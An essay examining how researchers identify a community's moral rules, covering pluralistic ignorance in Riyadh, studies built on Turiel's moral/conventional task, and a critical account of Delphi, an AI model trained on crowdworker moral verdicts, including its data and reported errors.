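Some of this underestimation would occur even if nobody feared disapproval. Support in the United States was 100 per cent after rounding, so American guesses could hardly be too high, and careless ones would lower the average. The same study asked other respondents about a much less popular idea, giving women priority for leadership positions. People in 20 countries overestimated support for it, by as much as 20 points in Poland. People seem to exaggerate the size of whichever side is the minority. *Rethinking pluralistic ignorance* reports a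 similar pattern in five experiments on climate action, in which participants underestimated broad support for action but overestimated rare behaviour with real consequences. A gap between private and perceived opinion therefore does not by itself show that fear of the neighbours sustains an unpopular rule. An inquirer also needs evidence, like that from Riyadh, that people behave differently once they learn what others really think.

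National opinion may not be the right thing to ask about, since people may care more about their colleagues than about strangers. In an earlier version of the study, Bursztyn, Cappelen and colleagues (2024) tested this with about 500 Texans. Telling them how many Americans supported priority for women also changed what they believed about other Texans and their own co-workers.

Correcting people's beliefs does not always change what they do. Bursztyn, Cappelen and colleagues cite experiments in Indonesia and Colombia that fit the Saudi result. But a 2022 review by Bursztyn and David Yang, which Alkhuzam and colleagues discuss, found that such corrections have small effects when researchers measure them later rather than immediately. A field study of meat-eating, *Attempts to correct pluralistic ignorance* (2026), concludes that simple messages may not be enough and that supermarkets may also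 have to change their prices and product placement. *The cultural evolution of pluralistic ignorance* (Gelfand, 2026) offers a possible reason for the mixed results. In its mathematical model, accurate information works best in cultures with flexible norms, while in strict cultures it helps more to make speaking up easier. The Riyadh result suggests that information can have some effect even in a fairly strict culture.

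### A rule that everyone enforces and few believe

Bursztyn, Cappelen and colleagues define social norms as the sanctions and rewards that encourage a behaviour, but they measure a country's "actual norm" by the share of people who say they support a policy. The definition and the measure could give opposite results. Suppose 87 of the 100 men in a town privately see nothing wrong with a wife working in a shop, but all 100 speak coldly of any neighbour whose wife does so, because each thinks the others expect him to. Does the town's conventional morality forbid wives from working in shops?

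There is a good case that the community has a moral rule against women taking such jobs, even if the men don't privately believe in it. A woman who takes the job faces the same blame as she would if everyone meant it, and children learn the rule from what adults say aloud. On Hart's account, people show that they accept a rule by criticising lapses and treating the criticism as fair, whatever they feel, and all 100 men do this. A banknote has value as long as each person expects the others to take it, even if everyone privately regards it as a piece of paper. Perhaps a moral rule can exist in the same way.

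The case for saying no begins with the fact that the banknote's value consists of other people's willingness to accept it, whereas people don't usually think that their neighbours' disapproval is what makes an act wrong. A man who would be glad for his wife to work if nobody talked about it thinks her taking the job would be unwise, not wrong. Only 13 men in this town hold the standard, so it is hardly shared. The other 87 are mistaken about each other's views. A judge who enforced the rule out of respect for the town's convictions would be deferring to convictions that most of the town does not have.

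The case for no seems stronger the more the criticism is pretence. The town does have a rule, and anyone advising the woman should warn her about it, but calling it the town's morality attributes to 87 men a belief they don't hold. Some of the 87, though, may see no point in the rule and still sincerely think it disrespectful to flout something their neighbours care about. Their moral standard concerns respect for neighbours rather than women's work, and it would stop counting against the shop job once they learned what the neighbours really thought. An inquirer could tell these men from the pretenders by asking, in confidence, whether the neighbour had done anything to feel guilty about.

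Nobody knows how closely Riyadh in 2017 resembled this town, because the researchers asked men what they believed but not whether they had ever criticised a neighbour whose wife worked. The 13 per cent who opposed women's work may have done nearly all the criticising while the rest said nothing. That would fit the finding that most men rarely discussed the subject. If so, only a minority supported the rule, and a visitor who took the others' silence for agreement would have wrongly concluded that the whole city shared it.

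## The test psychologists use to tell moral rules from conventions

When the men in Riyadh agreed that women should be allowed to work, the researchers did not ask whether they meant a moral "should". Even long conversations may not settle this. The philosopher Ladd interviewed Navajo people in the American Southwest and described their ethics in *The Structure of a Moral Code* (1957). Much of what he heard sounded like advice on staying out of trouble. A man should not steal, because the owner will find out and make him pay, and he should help his neighbours, because one day he will need their help. Ladd had to decide whether this was a moral code or only prudence.

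Ladd counted a piece of advice as moral if people treated it as outranking other advice and as legitimate, meaning that they could justify it by facts about people and the world and not just by somebody's say-so. He did not require it to aim at other people's good, which would have settled before he arrived whether the Navajo had a moral code. By his criterion they had one, and it was based on each person's own welfare. It still told people to look after one another, because nobody could do well among neighbours who were doing badly.

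Hart would probably have hesitated, because a man who avoids theft only to escape the consequences has not accepted a rule against it. Ladd could answer that someone who ranks a rule above others and can justify it has accepted it, whatever the justification. But his criterion seems too broad. In a community of anxious people, advice to save for old age could meet it, even though few of them would call a spendthrift immoral.

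Ladd printed his complete field notes, so readers can check how he classified each remark. But he also relied on very few informants, chiefly one respected older man. People who share a rule may defend it differently, and another Navajo might have said that stealing is wrong because it hurts the owner. Ladd's notes are good evidence of how one thoughtful man justified the rules, but much weaker evidence of why the Navajo in general kept them.

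### Hitting and pyjamas

In the 1970s, the developmental psychologist Elliot Turiel devised a quicker way to find out what kind of rule somebody has in mind, which psychologists now call the moral/conventional task. He had studied under Lawrence Kohlberg, who thought, like Jean Piaget before him, that young children see all rules alike. On Kohlberg's account, a small child who says something is wrong means little more than that people get punished for it. Turiel suspected that children tell moral rules from conventions much earlier than Kohlberg thought.

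Jotwell, a site where lawyers review one another's scholarship, uses the example of passing port at the table. Passing the decanter to the right may breach a hallowed custom, but we would not call it wrong in the way that rape is wrong, however common rape might be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* explains that Turiel took two ideas from philosophers who had tried to define morality: that a moral rule applies to everyone in similar circumstances, and that no institution can cancel a moral obligation. He turned both ideas into questions that a four-year-old can answer.

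| Question | Typical answer about hitting a child | Typical answer about wearing pyjamas to school |
|---|---|---|
| Is it wrong, and how bad is it? | Yes, very bad | Yes, but not so bad |
| What if the teacher said there was no rule against it? | Still wrong | Then it would be fine |
| What about at another school, in another country, or long ago? | Wrong there too | It depends on their rules |
| Why is it wrong? | It hurts him | You're not supposed to |

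Researchers classify a judgment as moral if the person says the act is wrong, would be wrong even with permission, and is wrong elsewhere too. If permission or a different place would make the act acceptable, they classify the judgment as conventional. They also ask why the act is wrong, to check Turiel's further claim that moral judgments concern harm, justice or rights, while people defend conventions by citing custom, good order or the risk of punishment.

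Over the next decade Turiel and his colleagues ran the task many times, using acts that they considered clear examples of each kind. Stealing and breaking someone's toys were moral offences, and chewing gum in class and calling the teacher by her first name were conventional ones. Children nearly always answered as Turiel expected, and most did so by age four. Other researchers found the same pattern in several countries and religions, and among autistic children. Kohlberg and Piaget had underestimated small children.

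Hitting someone is also a worse offence than wearing pyjamas, so it is less clear what the children were distinguishing. In a 2002 conference paper, Elizabeth Fitton and Ann Dowker compared moral and conventional offences that children thought equally serious, and found that the children did not treat the two kinds differently. If this result is sound, the early studies may partly have measured how bad each act seemed.

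The question about permission is the most useful part of the task for someone studying a community's morality, because an interviewer can use it to apply Hart's observation that nobody can repeal a moral rule.

### The son's haircut and the widow's fish

The anthropologist Richard Shweder and two colleagues took similar questions to Bhubaneswar, a city in eastern India. In a study published in 1987, they described 39 practices to Hindus who lived around a medieval temple and to Americans from a middle-class neighbourhood near the University of Chicago. Both groups thought it morally wrong for a man to kick a sleeping dog. The Americans saw nothing wrong with an eldest son having a haircut and eating chicken the day after his father died, or with a widow eating fish two or three times a week. The Hindus, who treated hardly any rules as mere conventions, considered both to be serious offences,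 and their answers to Shweder's questions fitted the moral pattern.

Turiel, Melanie Killen and Charles Helwig replied that the people who condemned these acts believed they were harmful. The Hindus believed that if the son ate chicken, his father's soul would not receive salvation. They also believed that fish, a "hot" food, might arouse the widow and lead her to have sex, which would offend her husband's spirit and cause great suffering. On this view, people in Chicago and Bhubaneswar agreed that harming others is wrong but disagreed about which acts do so.

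This is a good reply, and an inquirer who reported only the rule about haircuts would exaggerate the moral difference between the two cities. But the reply also makes Turiel's claim about harm hard to refute, because people who condemn an act can nearly always name someone it harms, and they may think of that victim after they have condemned it. The psychologist Kurt Gray and his colleagues have argued that people typically picture a moral wrong as one person intentionally making another suffer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the definition of morality objects that Gray's links between wrongdoing and suffering are sometimes very loose. For example, Gray counts defiance of authority as harmful on the grounds that authority helps people settle conflicts peacefully.

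Shweder could have asked the Hindus to suppose that the father's soul was safe. If they no longer minded the haircut, Turiel was right about them. If they still condemned it, they had another reason besides the danger to the soul. Dworkin's test by reasons also requires follow-up questions like this. The answer would help explain the rule, but Bhubaneswar had the rule either way. A widow who ate fish there could expect her neighbours to condemn her, whichever theory was correct.

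### Harmless offences in three cities

Jonathan Haidt, Silvia Koller and Maria Dias tried to deal with Turiel's reply by inventing acts with no victim and asking participants whether anybody was hurt. In one story, a family eats its pet dog after a car has killed it. In another, a man buys a dead chicken every week, has sex with it, cooks it and eats it. In 1993 they reported the reactions of 360 people in Philadelphia and two Brazilian cities, the fairly rich and westernised Porto Alegre and the much poorer Recife. They interviewed richer and poorer children and adults in each city.

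People in Recife were the most likely to treat such acts as moral offences, people in Philadelphia were the least likely, and people in Porto Alegre were in between. But social class made a much bigger difference than location. Haidt later wrote that students at his own university in Philadelphia were the only group in which a majority, 73 per cent, could tolerate the story about the chicken. Some participants claimed to see a victim. When Haidt excluded these participants, the differences between the groups grew, though we would expect them to shrink if beliefs about hidden harm explained them.

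But Haidt's questions were a weaker test of moral judgment than Turiel's. He asked whether someone should stop or punish the man, and whether it was all right for one country to have the custom and another not to. He did not ask whether the act would still be wrong if an authority allowed it. Turiel's colleagues reject questions about punishment as a test of moral judgment because people also punish breaches of convention. Someone could want the police to stop the man with the chicken for the same reason they would want them to stop a man undressing in the park, without having any view about what an authority could permit.

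The finding about class matters for deciding whose beliefs count. A researcher who interviewed only students would have described Philadelphia as tolerant, although its poorer residents condemned many of the acts the students tolerated.

Edward Royzman, Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin suggested another explanation in 2014. To answer a question such as "What if everyone agreed that pyjamas were fine at work?", people have to imagine a world without the rule and judge the act there. They gave American adults the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short set of problems whose obvious answers are wrong. Those who scored badly were more likely to say that wearing pyjamas to work would not be OK even in a culture where everyone had agreed to allow it. Royzman and colleagues speculated that Haidt's poorer participants also had difficulty imagining a world without the rule, and that their values might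 not differ much from those of the rich.

They did not compare rich and poor participants, so this explanation of Haidt's result is only a guess. But an interviewer can guard against the problem by asking whether wearing pyjamas to work would be wrong even if nobody minded. If a respondent says yes, the same answer about another rule is little evidence that they consider that rule moral.

### Spitting at a dinner party

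In 2002 the philosopher Shaun Nichols proposed that the task really picks out rules that people have strong feelings about. On his account, people learn all their rules from others, but some breaches upset them, and they condemn these breaches whatever the authorities say. If he is right, people will treat rules against disgusting behaviour much like rules against hitting, because seeing something disgusting is upsetting, just as seeing someone suffer is.

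Nichols described a dinner party at which a guest spits into his water glass before drinking from it. He then asked whether this would be OK if the hosts had said beforehand that anyone could spit in their food or drink. People answered more as they had about hitting than as they had about pyjamas, though they gave disgust as their reason. Participants who scored low on a questionnaire about sensitivity to disgust were more willing than the others to accept that the hosts' permission made it OK.

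Nichols had not asked whether anyone was harmed. Royzman, Robert Leeman and Jonathan Baron repeated the experiment in 2009 and asked whether Bill's action had negatively affected anyone. Seventy-one per cent of participants said it had affected the other guests, and these participants were more likely to say it would be wrong even if the hosts allowed it. In a second experiment, the researchers gave people the disgust questionnaire two weeks before the story. People's sensitivity to disgust was then unrelated to whether they would still condemn Bill in a place where nobody objected to spitting.

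The second experiment is stronger evidence against Nichols. The 71 per cent figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because the guests presumably objected mainly to being disgusted. In their later paper, Royzman, Landy and Goodwin themselves distinguished harms that depend on existing norms from harms that do not. Torturing a puppy hurts it whatever people think, while wearing pyjamas to school bothers only people who expect proper clothes. It is hard to tell which kind of harm Bill did, because nobody has asked guests who grew up where spitting in one's own glass is normal.

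### Whipping, spanking and slavery

Shweder, Haidt and Nichols looked for harmless acts that people treat as moral offences. Kelly, Stich and colleagues (2007), in *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction*, looked for harmful acts that people do not treat as moral offences. They noticed that earlier researchers had asked almost only about harms that children might do to one another in a schoolyard.

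In 1995 the psychologist James Blair gave the test to ten psychopathic killers in prison and ten other offenders. The psychopaths responded alike to moral and conventional offences, while the others told them apart. Some philosophers concluded that psychopaths do not understand what makes an act morally wrong and so should not be held responsible. In 2012 Eyal Aharoni and colleagues tested 109 offenders using a forced-choice format, which made it harder to impress the researchers by condemning everything equally. They found no relation between a prisoner's overall psychopathy score and his performance.

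Kelly and colleagues recruited 1,635 adult volunteers online. Each participant read two versions of one story and said whether the act was OK in each. In one story, a teacher spanks a boy who keeps hitting other children. The law and her principal forbid spanking in one version and allow it in the other. In another story, a sergeant threatens and physically abuses elite commandos during mock interrogations.

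| Act | OK if allowed | OK if forbidden | Smallest share who changed their answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusing military trainees | 58% | 9% | 49% |
| Spanking a pupil | 44% | 5% | 39% |
| Hitting | 52% | 14% | 38% |
| Whipping | 22% | 6% | 16% |
| Abusing prisoners | 15% | 1% | 14% |
| Pulling hair | 14% | 4% | 10% |

The last column is the difference between the other two, so at least 39 per cent of participants accepted the spanking only with permission. For these people, whether the spanking is wrong depends on an authority, which is how Turiel expected people to think about pyjamas.

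Some results in the table also support Turiel's view. For four of the six acts, most participants said the act was not OK even with permission. The exceptions were hitting and the abuse of trainees. The versions also differ in more than whether the act is permitted, because a teacher who spanks a pupil against the law is disobeying orders as well as hurting a child. Someone may think spanking is fair discipline and object only to the disobedience. This person does not believe that an authority can make a wrongful harm right, because they never thought the harm was wrongful.

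In 2009, Paulo Sousa, Colin Holbrook and Jared Piazza ran a modified version of the study and asked people to explain their answers. They concluded that people who think a harmful act is unjust or violates someone's rights condemn it whether or not it is permitted. This fits the results better than Turiel's simpler claim about harm, but it is less informative, because calling an act unjust is already close to calling it morally wrong.

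Kelly and colleagues also tested whether people extend their judgments to other times and places. Many participants thought it was OK for an officer to whip a drunken sailor 300 years ago, but not in 2004. Eleven per cent accepted slavery in ancient Greece and Rome, and 7 per cent in the American South. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small, and about nine in ten participants condemned both.

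The result for whipping is larger but harder to interpret. In the story, there was no law against whipping 300 years ago and almost everyone approved of it. A participant who says it was "OK for Mr. Williams to whip the sailor" may be excusing Mr. Williams because he could hardly have known better, without approving of the whipping. An interviewer can separate excuse from approval by asking first whether the act was wrong and then whether the person deserves blame. In most of the stories, participants' answers also depended on which version they read first.

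The same study also tested Nichols's theory. Seventy-four per cent of participants thought it was OK for people in foreign cultures to eat parts of their dead relatives at funerals, and 56 per cent thought so when the mourners lived in Northern California. So at least two fifths of those who condemned the Californians did not condemn the foreigners. If funeral cannibalism disgusts people, disgust is not enough to make them apply a rule everywhere.

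In 2015, Daniel Fessler, Clark Barrett and colleagues extended this work to adults in five small-scale communities, including villagers in the Bolivian Amazon, and two large-scale societies. The acts included theft, wife-beating and rape. People generally thought such acts less bad if they had happened long ago or far away, or if a local authority had said they were acceptable. Piazza and Sousa objected that a person who lowers a rating from "very bad" to "bad" still thinks the act is wrong. The objection is fair if the question is whether a judgment counts as moral, but the study does show that distance and permission can make people condemn even violent crimes less. If people also blame distant offenders less, someone who asks them only about cases abroad will underestimate how strictly they judge their neighbours.

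### Wrongs without victims

In Mongolia (2016) and China (2020), Renatas Berniūnas and colleagues combined the best features of the earlier studies. Like Haidt, they asked participants whether offensive acts harmed anyone, including eating a pet dog, cleaning a toilet with the national flag and defecating in a Buddhist temple. They also asked questions close to Turiel's about authority and other places. Participants often said that an act harmed nobody but still gave the answers that mark a moral judgment.

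This is the strongest evidence that harm does not define what people treat as moral. Turiel could partly defend his definition, since it also covers justice and rights, and many of the Mongolian participants saw something unfair in offences of every kind. But it is hard to see how misusing a flag in private is unjust, unless people use "unfair" as a general word for bad conduct.

Turiel had already met the problem in the United States, when he, Carolyn Hildebrandt and Cecilia Wainryb asked high school and college students about disputed subjects including abortion, pornography and incest. Students who condemned abortion often mentioned harm to the unborn child, as his theory predicted. But a substantial number of those who condemned incest said it was wrong in every country and regardless of the law, which made their judgment moral by Turiel's criteria, even though they mostly appealed to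 nature, religion or custom instead of harm.

Turiel and his co-authors recognised this in their 1991 monograph and chose not to call the judgment moral. They thought it more precise to keep the word for straightforward cases of harm, unfairness or violated rights. Researchers may define their terms as they like, but a definition chosen this way cannot also be a discovery about where morality ends. Ten years earlier, Turiel had written, in a chapter with Shweder, that the meaning of "morality" is "something discovered, not stipulated".

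### Where the criteria came from

Turiel took his questions from a debate that philosophers never settled. R. M. Hare thought that moral rules must be universal, and Alasdair MacIntyre replied that many moral judgments are not. Other philosophers said that a moral rule must override all others, or that people must enforce it through reproach, or that those who break it must feel guilty. Followers of Wittgenstein denied that any feature is common to all moral judgments. Turiel picked some of the proposed features and used them to decide which judgments were moral. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that he did not try to resolve the philosophers' disputes.

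His choice affects the results. In 1993 Larry Nucci and Turiel found that Orthodox Jewish children thought no authority could cancel certain religious rules, but did not think the rules bound everyone else. These rules are not moral if a moral rule must apply to everybody, but they may well be if a moral rule only has to override other considerations and make people feel guilty when they break it.

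The test may also be circular. Researchers first used their own sense of what is moral to choose hitting and stealing as clear moral offences. They found a pattern in how people answered questions about these cases, then used that pattern to decide whether a haircut in Bhubaneswar was a moral matter. If the first cases were unrepresentative, the pattern may be typical only of American schoolyards.

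Turiel's best defence is that scientists sometimes proceed this way with good results. Chemists began with things that everybody called gold, looked for what they had in common, and discovered an element. They can now say that fool's gold is not gold, and nobody accuses them of circular reasoning. Kelly and colleagues suggested that moral judgment might be a natural kind, as gold is, and the philosopher Victor Kumar developed the idea. Psychologists would begin with obvious moral judgments and find a cluster of features that reliably occur together, such as independence from authority and application to all places and times. They could then use the cluster to classify doubtful cases.

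The defence works only if the features occur together. Gold would be a less useful category if half of all gold had the wrong atomic number. Kumar allows for exceptions, and the schoolyard studies contain few. But some features occurred without others among Nucci and Turiel's orthodox children, and college students in Nichols's study thought that no host could permit spitting, though they did not condemn it everywhere. Stephen Stich, one of Kelly's co-authors, argued in 2019 that the studies of whipping, spanking and rape are a major challenge to the defence.

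The encyclopedia calls the success of the defence "very much an open question", and it remains so in 2026, partly because psychologists have tested a narrow range of offences. Few have asked Turiel's questions about apostasy, marrying a cousin, speaking ill of the dead or failing to circumcise a son, although some communities take these very seriously.

Some psychologists now think they can do without a single correct definition of morality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 2023 proposal by Audun Dahl, who defines morality in terms of obligations concerning others' welfare, rights, fairness and justice, but does not claim that this is the only acceptable definition. He asks researchers to state which sense of "moral" they are using, and to choose one that they can apply without endorsing anybody's values and that separates moral attitudes from other attitudes about how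 to behave. This is sensible advice for studying conventional morality, because researchers need to know what attitude people take toward a rule more than which rules deserve to be called moral.

### Questions to ask about a rule

An inquirer can use the task without assuming that it detects a natural kind. The students at King Saud University in Riyadh mostly thought that a preschool child is likely to suffer if its mother works, but that does not show whether they thought it morally wrong for her to take a job. An interviewer could ask them:

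1. Would it be wrong for the mother of a three-year-old to take a job in a shop, or only unwise or unusual?
2. Would it hurt or wrong anyone? Suppose that the child turned out to be perfectly happy. Would it still be wrong?
3. Suppose that the government said it was fine. Suppose that religious scholars did, or everybody in the neighbourhood. Would it still be wrong?
4. Would it be wrong for a mother in another country with the same choices?
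5. If nobody else ever found out, would she have anything to feel guilty about? Would you think worse of a neighbour who did it?

The interviewer should also ask the same questions about hitting a child and about wearing pyjamas to work, to check that the respondent is willing to imagine a world with different rules. The respondent treats the rule against the mother's job as moral if the answers about it resemble those about hitting, and as a convention if they resemble those about pyjamas. Many people's answers about the job will resemble neither set.

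Some people may stop objecting if they imagine the child is happy. Their moral rule is that parents should not let their children suffer, and they object to the job because of a belief about what makes children suffer. The inquirer should record the rule and the belief separately, because new evidence about childcare could change the belief without changing the rule.

Others may keep objecting even though they cannot name anyone who suffers. If they also say that the mother should feel guilty and that nobody could permit the act, their objection belongs in an account of the community's morality. A researcher who defines morality by harm may leave it out, but should tell readers so, because otherwise they will think the community has no such rule.

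When permission changes someone's answer, the interviewer needs to find out why. A woman might say the job would be fine if religious scholars approved of it. She may believe their approval would make it right, much as a headmaster can allow pyjamas, or she may trust them to know what is right, as a patient trusts a doctor to know what is healthy. Asking "Could the scholars be mistaken about this?" will often show which she believes. If she says yes, she thinks whether the job is right doesn't depend on their approval, and her objection is a moral belief that she holds on their authority.

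A respondent may also think that the rule binds only Saudis, or only Muslims. Turiel's criteria would then not classify the rule as moral. This seems too strict for the study of conventional morality, because members of a community may expect more of one another than of strangers. If members blame one another for breaking the rule and do not think their leaders could abolish it, the inquirer should count it as part of the community's morality and note that it applies only to members. Some of these rules will be religious observances that members distinguish from morality, so it is worth asking them whether they consider the rule a moral one.

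Last, some people will call the job wrong in answer to every question except the fifth. If they would not think worse of the neighbour and see nothing for her to feel guilty about, they are probably giving an opinion about how families should live, or repeating what they think others expect them to say. The inquirer should report how many people gave each pattern of answers instead of averaging everyone's answers into a score for how wrong the job is. A city where a third of people hold a moral rule against the job and the rest see it as unwise is very different from one where everyone mildly disapproves.

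## Delphi: a language model trained on crowd judgments

No interviewer has time to ask follow-up questions about every act that might matter to a community. In October 2021 the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, put online a language model called Delphi that returned a verdict on whatever a visitor typed. It returned "it's good" for "helping a friend" and "it's bad" for "helping a friend spread fake news".

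In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) describe training Delphi on 1.7 million verdicts about everyday acts instead of giving it moral principles. They argued that people have not agreed on general principles and that scientists should not choose them for everyone. They took this approach from the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 that a philosopher could present many people with moral situations and look for patterns in their judgments. Rawls expected the philosopher to write these patterns down as principles, much as Wellington tried to do with abortion, but Delphi stores its patterns as 11 billion numbers that nobody can translate into principles.

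### How the researchers built the training data

Jiang and colleagues assembled the verdicts, which they called the Commonsense Norm Bank, from five existing datasets.

| Dataset | Items in Norm Bank | What crowdworkers had done |
|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry | 1,449,134 | Written and labelled rules about everyday situations |
| Moral Stories | 144,000 | Written stories in which someone keeps or breaks one of those rules |
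| Scruples | 28,296 | Chosen the less ethical of two acts |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | 28,242 | Judged whether social media posts were offensive |
| ETHICS | 20,948 | Judged short, clear-cut scenarios |

Social Chemistry supplied about 87 per cent of the items. Forbes, Hwang and colleagues (2020) collected 104,000 one-line situations for *Social Chemistry 101*. About 62,000 were titles of posts on two Reddit forums, one for confessions and one called "Am I the Asshole?", where people ask strangers to judge their quarrels. The rest were sentences from very short stories and headlines from the advice column Dear Abby. For each situation, such as "Not wanting to hangout with sick girlfriend", a worker wrote one to five rules inspired by it, as if teaching a five-year-old how to behave. Each rule had to combine a judgment with an action, as in "It is rude to run a blender at 5am". The workers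 wrote 292,000 rules in total.

Jiang and colleagues then made more training examples from the rules. They turned each action into a question, attached the original situation to it, and varied the grammar. For yes/no questions, they also used software to reverse each rule, so that "it's okay to turn down trips you don't want to attend" became "it's wrong to turn down trips you don't want to attend". They trained Delphi to agree with the first and reject the second. They described its task as predicting whether "general society" would agree, although the evidence of what general society thought was usually a rule that one worker had written.

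Most of the data could not record disagreement. Fifty workers labelled each of 400 rules in Social Chemistry, but the other rules have only about 1.2 sets of labels each. The labellers also had to record the judgment that the rule's writer had intended, even if they disagreed with it. They could register doubt by estimating how many people would agree with the rule, from under about 1 per cent to over about 99 per cent, but these estimates are not among the fields that Jiang and colleagues list as training data. Including them would have helped only a little, because they are perceived norms, which can be very wrong, as they were among the husbands in Riyadh.

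The ETHICS dataset avoids disagreement by leaving out divisive subjects. Jiang and colleagues give mercy killing and capital punishment as examples. The dataset would therefore not help someone decide Repouille's case, which involved a mercy killing.

Delphi gave either a yes/no answer or a free-form one, which consisted of a class (good, discretionary or bad) and a short phrase such as "it's rude". To test the phrases, the researchers asked three crowdworkers whether each was plausible and took the majority's view. If the public splits 60 to 40 on a question, a panel of three drawn at random will side with the minority about a third of the time.

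Delphi's best-known score, 92.8 per cent, is the average of its results on the two kinds of question in this test. GPT-3, a general language model from OpenAI, scored 60.2 per cent, but on a test of classes instead of phrases, which is easier to automate. It reached 82.8 per cent on the crowdworkers' test after the researchers showed it 30 examples. All these models are now obsolete, so the comparison is only of historical interest.

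Delphi classified acts correctly 80 per cent of the time when the classes were good, discretionary and bad, and 93 per cent of the time when the researchers merged good and discretionary. Many of its mistakes were therefore about whether an act was admirable or merely acceptable. Hart used a similar distinction to separate a community's ideals from its duties.

### The people behind 1.7 million verdicts

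Only 137 people worked on Social Chemistry, so each would have written more than 2,000 rules on average. Forbes and colleagues report that 89 per cent of them were white, 7 per cent were Black, and 94 per cent had spent at least ten years in the United States. All 137 had passed a quiz and a review of sample rules. This screening was a sensible way to get clear sentences, but it also selected people willing to follow the researchers' idea of a good rule.

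The 137 workers had volunteered for paid online work, and nearly every rule reflected the opinion of only one or two of them. Even 137 people would have given a margin of error of about eight points if they had been a random sample of Americans and had all judged the same act. Adding more rules gave the researchers information about more acts, but not about more people.

The workers' backgrounds also affected their answers. On the 400 rules that 50 people labelled, women and city dwellers gave higher estimates than men and rural workers of how many people would agree with a judgment. The effects were small, but the workers were a fairly uniform group.

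In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025), Jiang, Hwang and colleagues make a narrower claim than in 2021. They describe a system that predicts the judgments of "US participants", and acknowledge that these were mostly educated, white crowdworkers. This is an improvement because it names a group whose opinions someone could check.

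Even so, some of Delphi's answers probably did not come from that group. Delphi labeled greeting someone with a kiss on the cheek "normal" in France and "rude" in Vietnam, although the researchers had not trained it on foreign customs. It presumably learned these from the web text used to train its underlying language model. It also labeled eating with the left hand in India "normal", though many people there consider it unclean. An inquirer cannot tell whether Delphi's answers about India reflect the views of Indians, the views of Americans writing about India, or the annotators' own customs.

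### Rewording the question

Delphi handled some changes of context well. It called killing a bear "wrong", killing one to save a child "okay", and killing one to please a child "wrong". Wellington had used changes like these to find the limits of a principle. The researchers wrote 259 situations to test Delphi on such changes, and it answered 88.7 per cent correctly.

Other changes should have made no difference, and did.

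| Act | Answer | Reworded act | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practising drums at 12:15pm | Okay | Practising drums at 12:30pm | Rude |
| Torturing a cat in secret | Cruel | Torturing a cat if others don't see it | Okay |
| Performing genocide | Wrong | Performing genocide if it creates jobs | Okay |

Jiang and colleagues reported these failures, and visitors to the website found more. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, Delphi gave approving answers about spending $15, $15,000 or $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children, and a disapproving one only at $15 billion. Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us. Now What?* notes that Delphi labeled becoming a robot "bad" but becoming a cyborg "acceptable".

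People are inconsistent too, as the voters of Ann Arbor were about democracy, but an inquirer who records their inconsistent answers learns something about them. A strange verdict from Delphi may just be an error in the model. Perhaps no Norm Bank annotator ever thought that drumming becomes rude at half past twelve. Delphi's reasonable-looking verdicts on acts that no annotator judged may also be errors, and people would need Delphi for exactly those acts.

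Jiang and colleagues later tried to reduce these errors with a second system, Delphi Hybrid. Given "mass genocide for greater good", it collects Delphi's verdicts on the sentence, on paraphrases of it, and on its parts, such as "mass genocide" alone. It adds verdicts from ten general rules, such as "do not kill", which the philosopher Bernard Gert had proposed as a description of the morality that thoughtful people already use. It then marks the verdicts that contradict one another, searches for the best set with few contradictions, and takes a majority vote within that set. The hybrid returned a negative verdict on this example, where Delphi alone had returned a neutral one.

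The hybrid did 3.7 points better than Delphi on hard cases from the website and 2.0 points worse on Norm Bank. Comparing paraphrases is useful when studying a community, since a verdict that depends on the wording is weak evidence of a standard. Adding Gert's rules is riskier. They will remove errors if they describe the community's morality correctly, but they may remove an exception that the community makes and Gert did not.

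More recent models have also given different answers at different levels of abstraction. *Position* (Kierans, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) discusses a 2024 experiment in which Nunes and colleagues gave language models one questionnaire about abstract values and another about concrete violations. The models' answers were consistent within each questionnaire but conflicted between the two. Anyone who consults a model about a community's morality therefore has to choose a level of abstraction, as a pollster does.

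### Rudeness, allergies and red lights

Delphi answered "it's bad" to "drinking soy milk if I'm allergic to soy". Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, point out that this is unhealthy, not unethical. They found that Delphi gave the same answer, "you shouldn't", to drinking coffee while pregnant and drinking coffee as a Mormon, though the first is a question of health and the second of religious law. They also objected to including political positions, such as Delphi's verdict on cleaning a toilet with a national flag.

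Unlike the soy milk example, the flag example is not decisive. In Berniūnas's studies in Mongolia and China, people's answers about such offences often indicated a moral judgment. An inquirer has to find out whether Americans regard misusing a flag as a moral offence, and Delphi's answer of "bad" does not show whether they do.

Forbes and colleagues had collected labels that could have helped pick out the rules that workers considered moral and felt pressure to keep. Workers marked each rule as one or more of morality, social norm, advice, or a plain statement of how things are. They also recorded whether the action was legal where they lived and how much pressure they felt from family, friends or society to do it or avoid it. The pressure ratings are the closest thing in the data to evidence of critical behaviour. Forbes and colleagues suggested that later users could filter the rules by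 category.

Jiang and colleagues included every kind of norm. They cited Kelly and colleagues' study of whipping and spanking, among other work, for the view that no coherent distinction separates moral norms from social conventions. Those studies found that people's answers do not always fall into the two patterns Turiel expected, but this does not show that people see no difference between running a blender at 5am and stealing one. Nobody asked the annotators whether permission would have changed their verdicts, as psychologists do in the moral/conventional task, so Norm Bank cannot show whether they drew the distinction.

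Delphi's phrases preserved some of the distinction. The model could return "rude" for talking loudly in a library, "dangerous" for throwing a metal ball and "wrong" for skipping work, but it put all three in the same class as cruelty.

Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* reports that the researchers also found that Delphi struggled with unlawful acts. The researchers thought that being in a hurry should never excuse running a red light, but were less sure about running one in an emergency or stealing to feed hungry children. A single verdict cannot express everything people may think in such cases, for example that an act is illegal but justified, and that a court should still impose a small fine.

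### A description that reads like advice

Talat and colleagues object more broadly that Delphi issued moral judgments instead of describing anyone's morality. In their reply to critics, Jiang and colleagues distinguish reporting that people think abandoning babies is bad from asserting that it is bad, but Delphi's answers were assertions. The website printed "it's wrong" when the evidence supported at most "our annotators would probably call this wrong".

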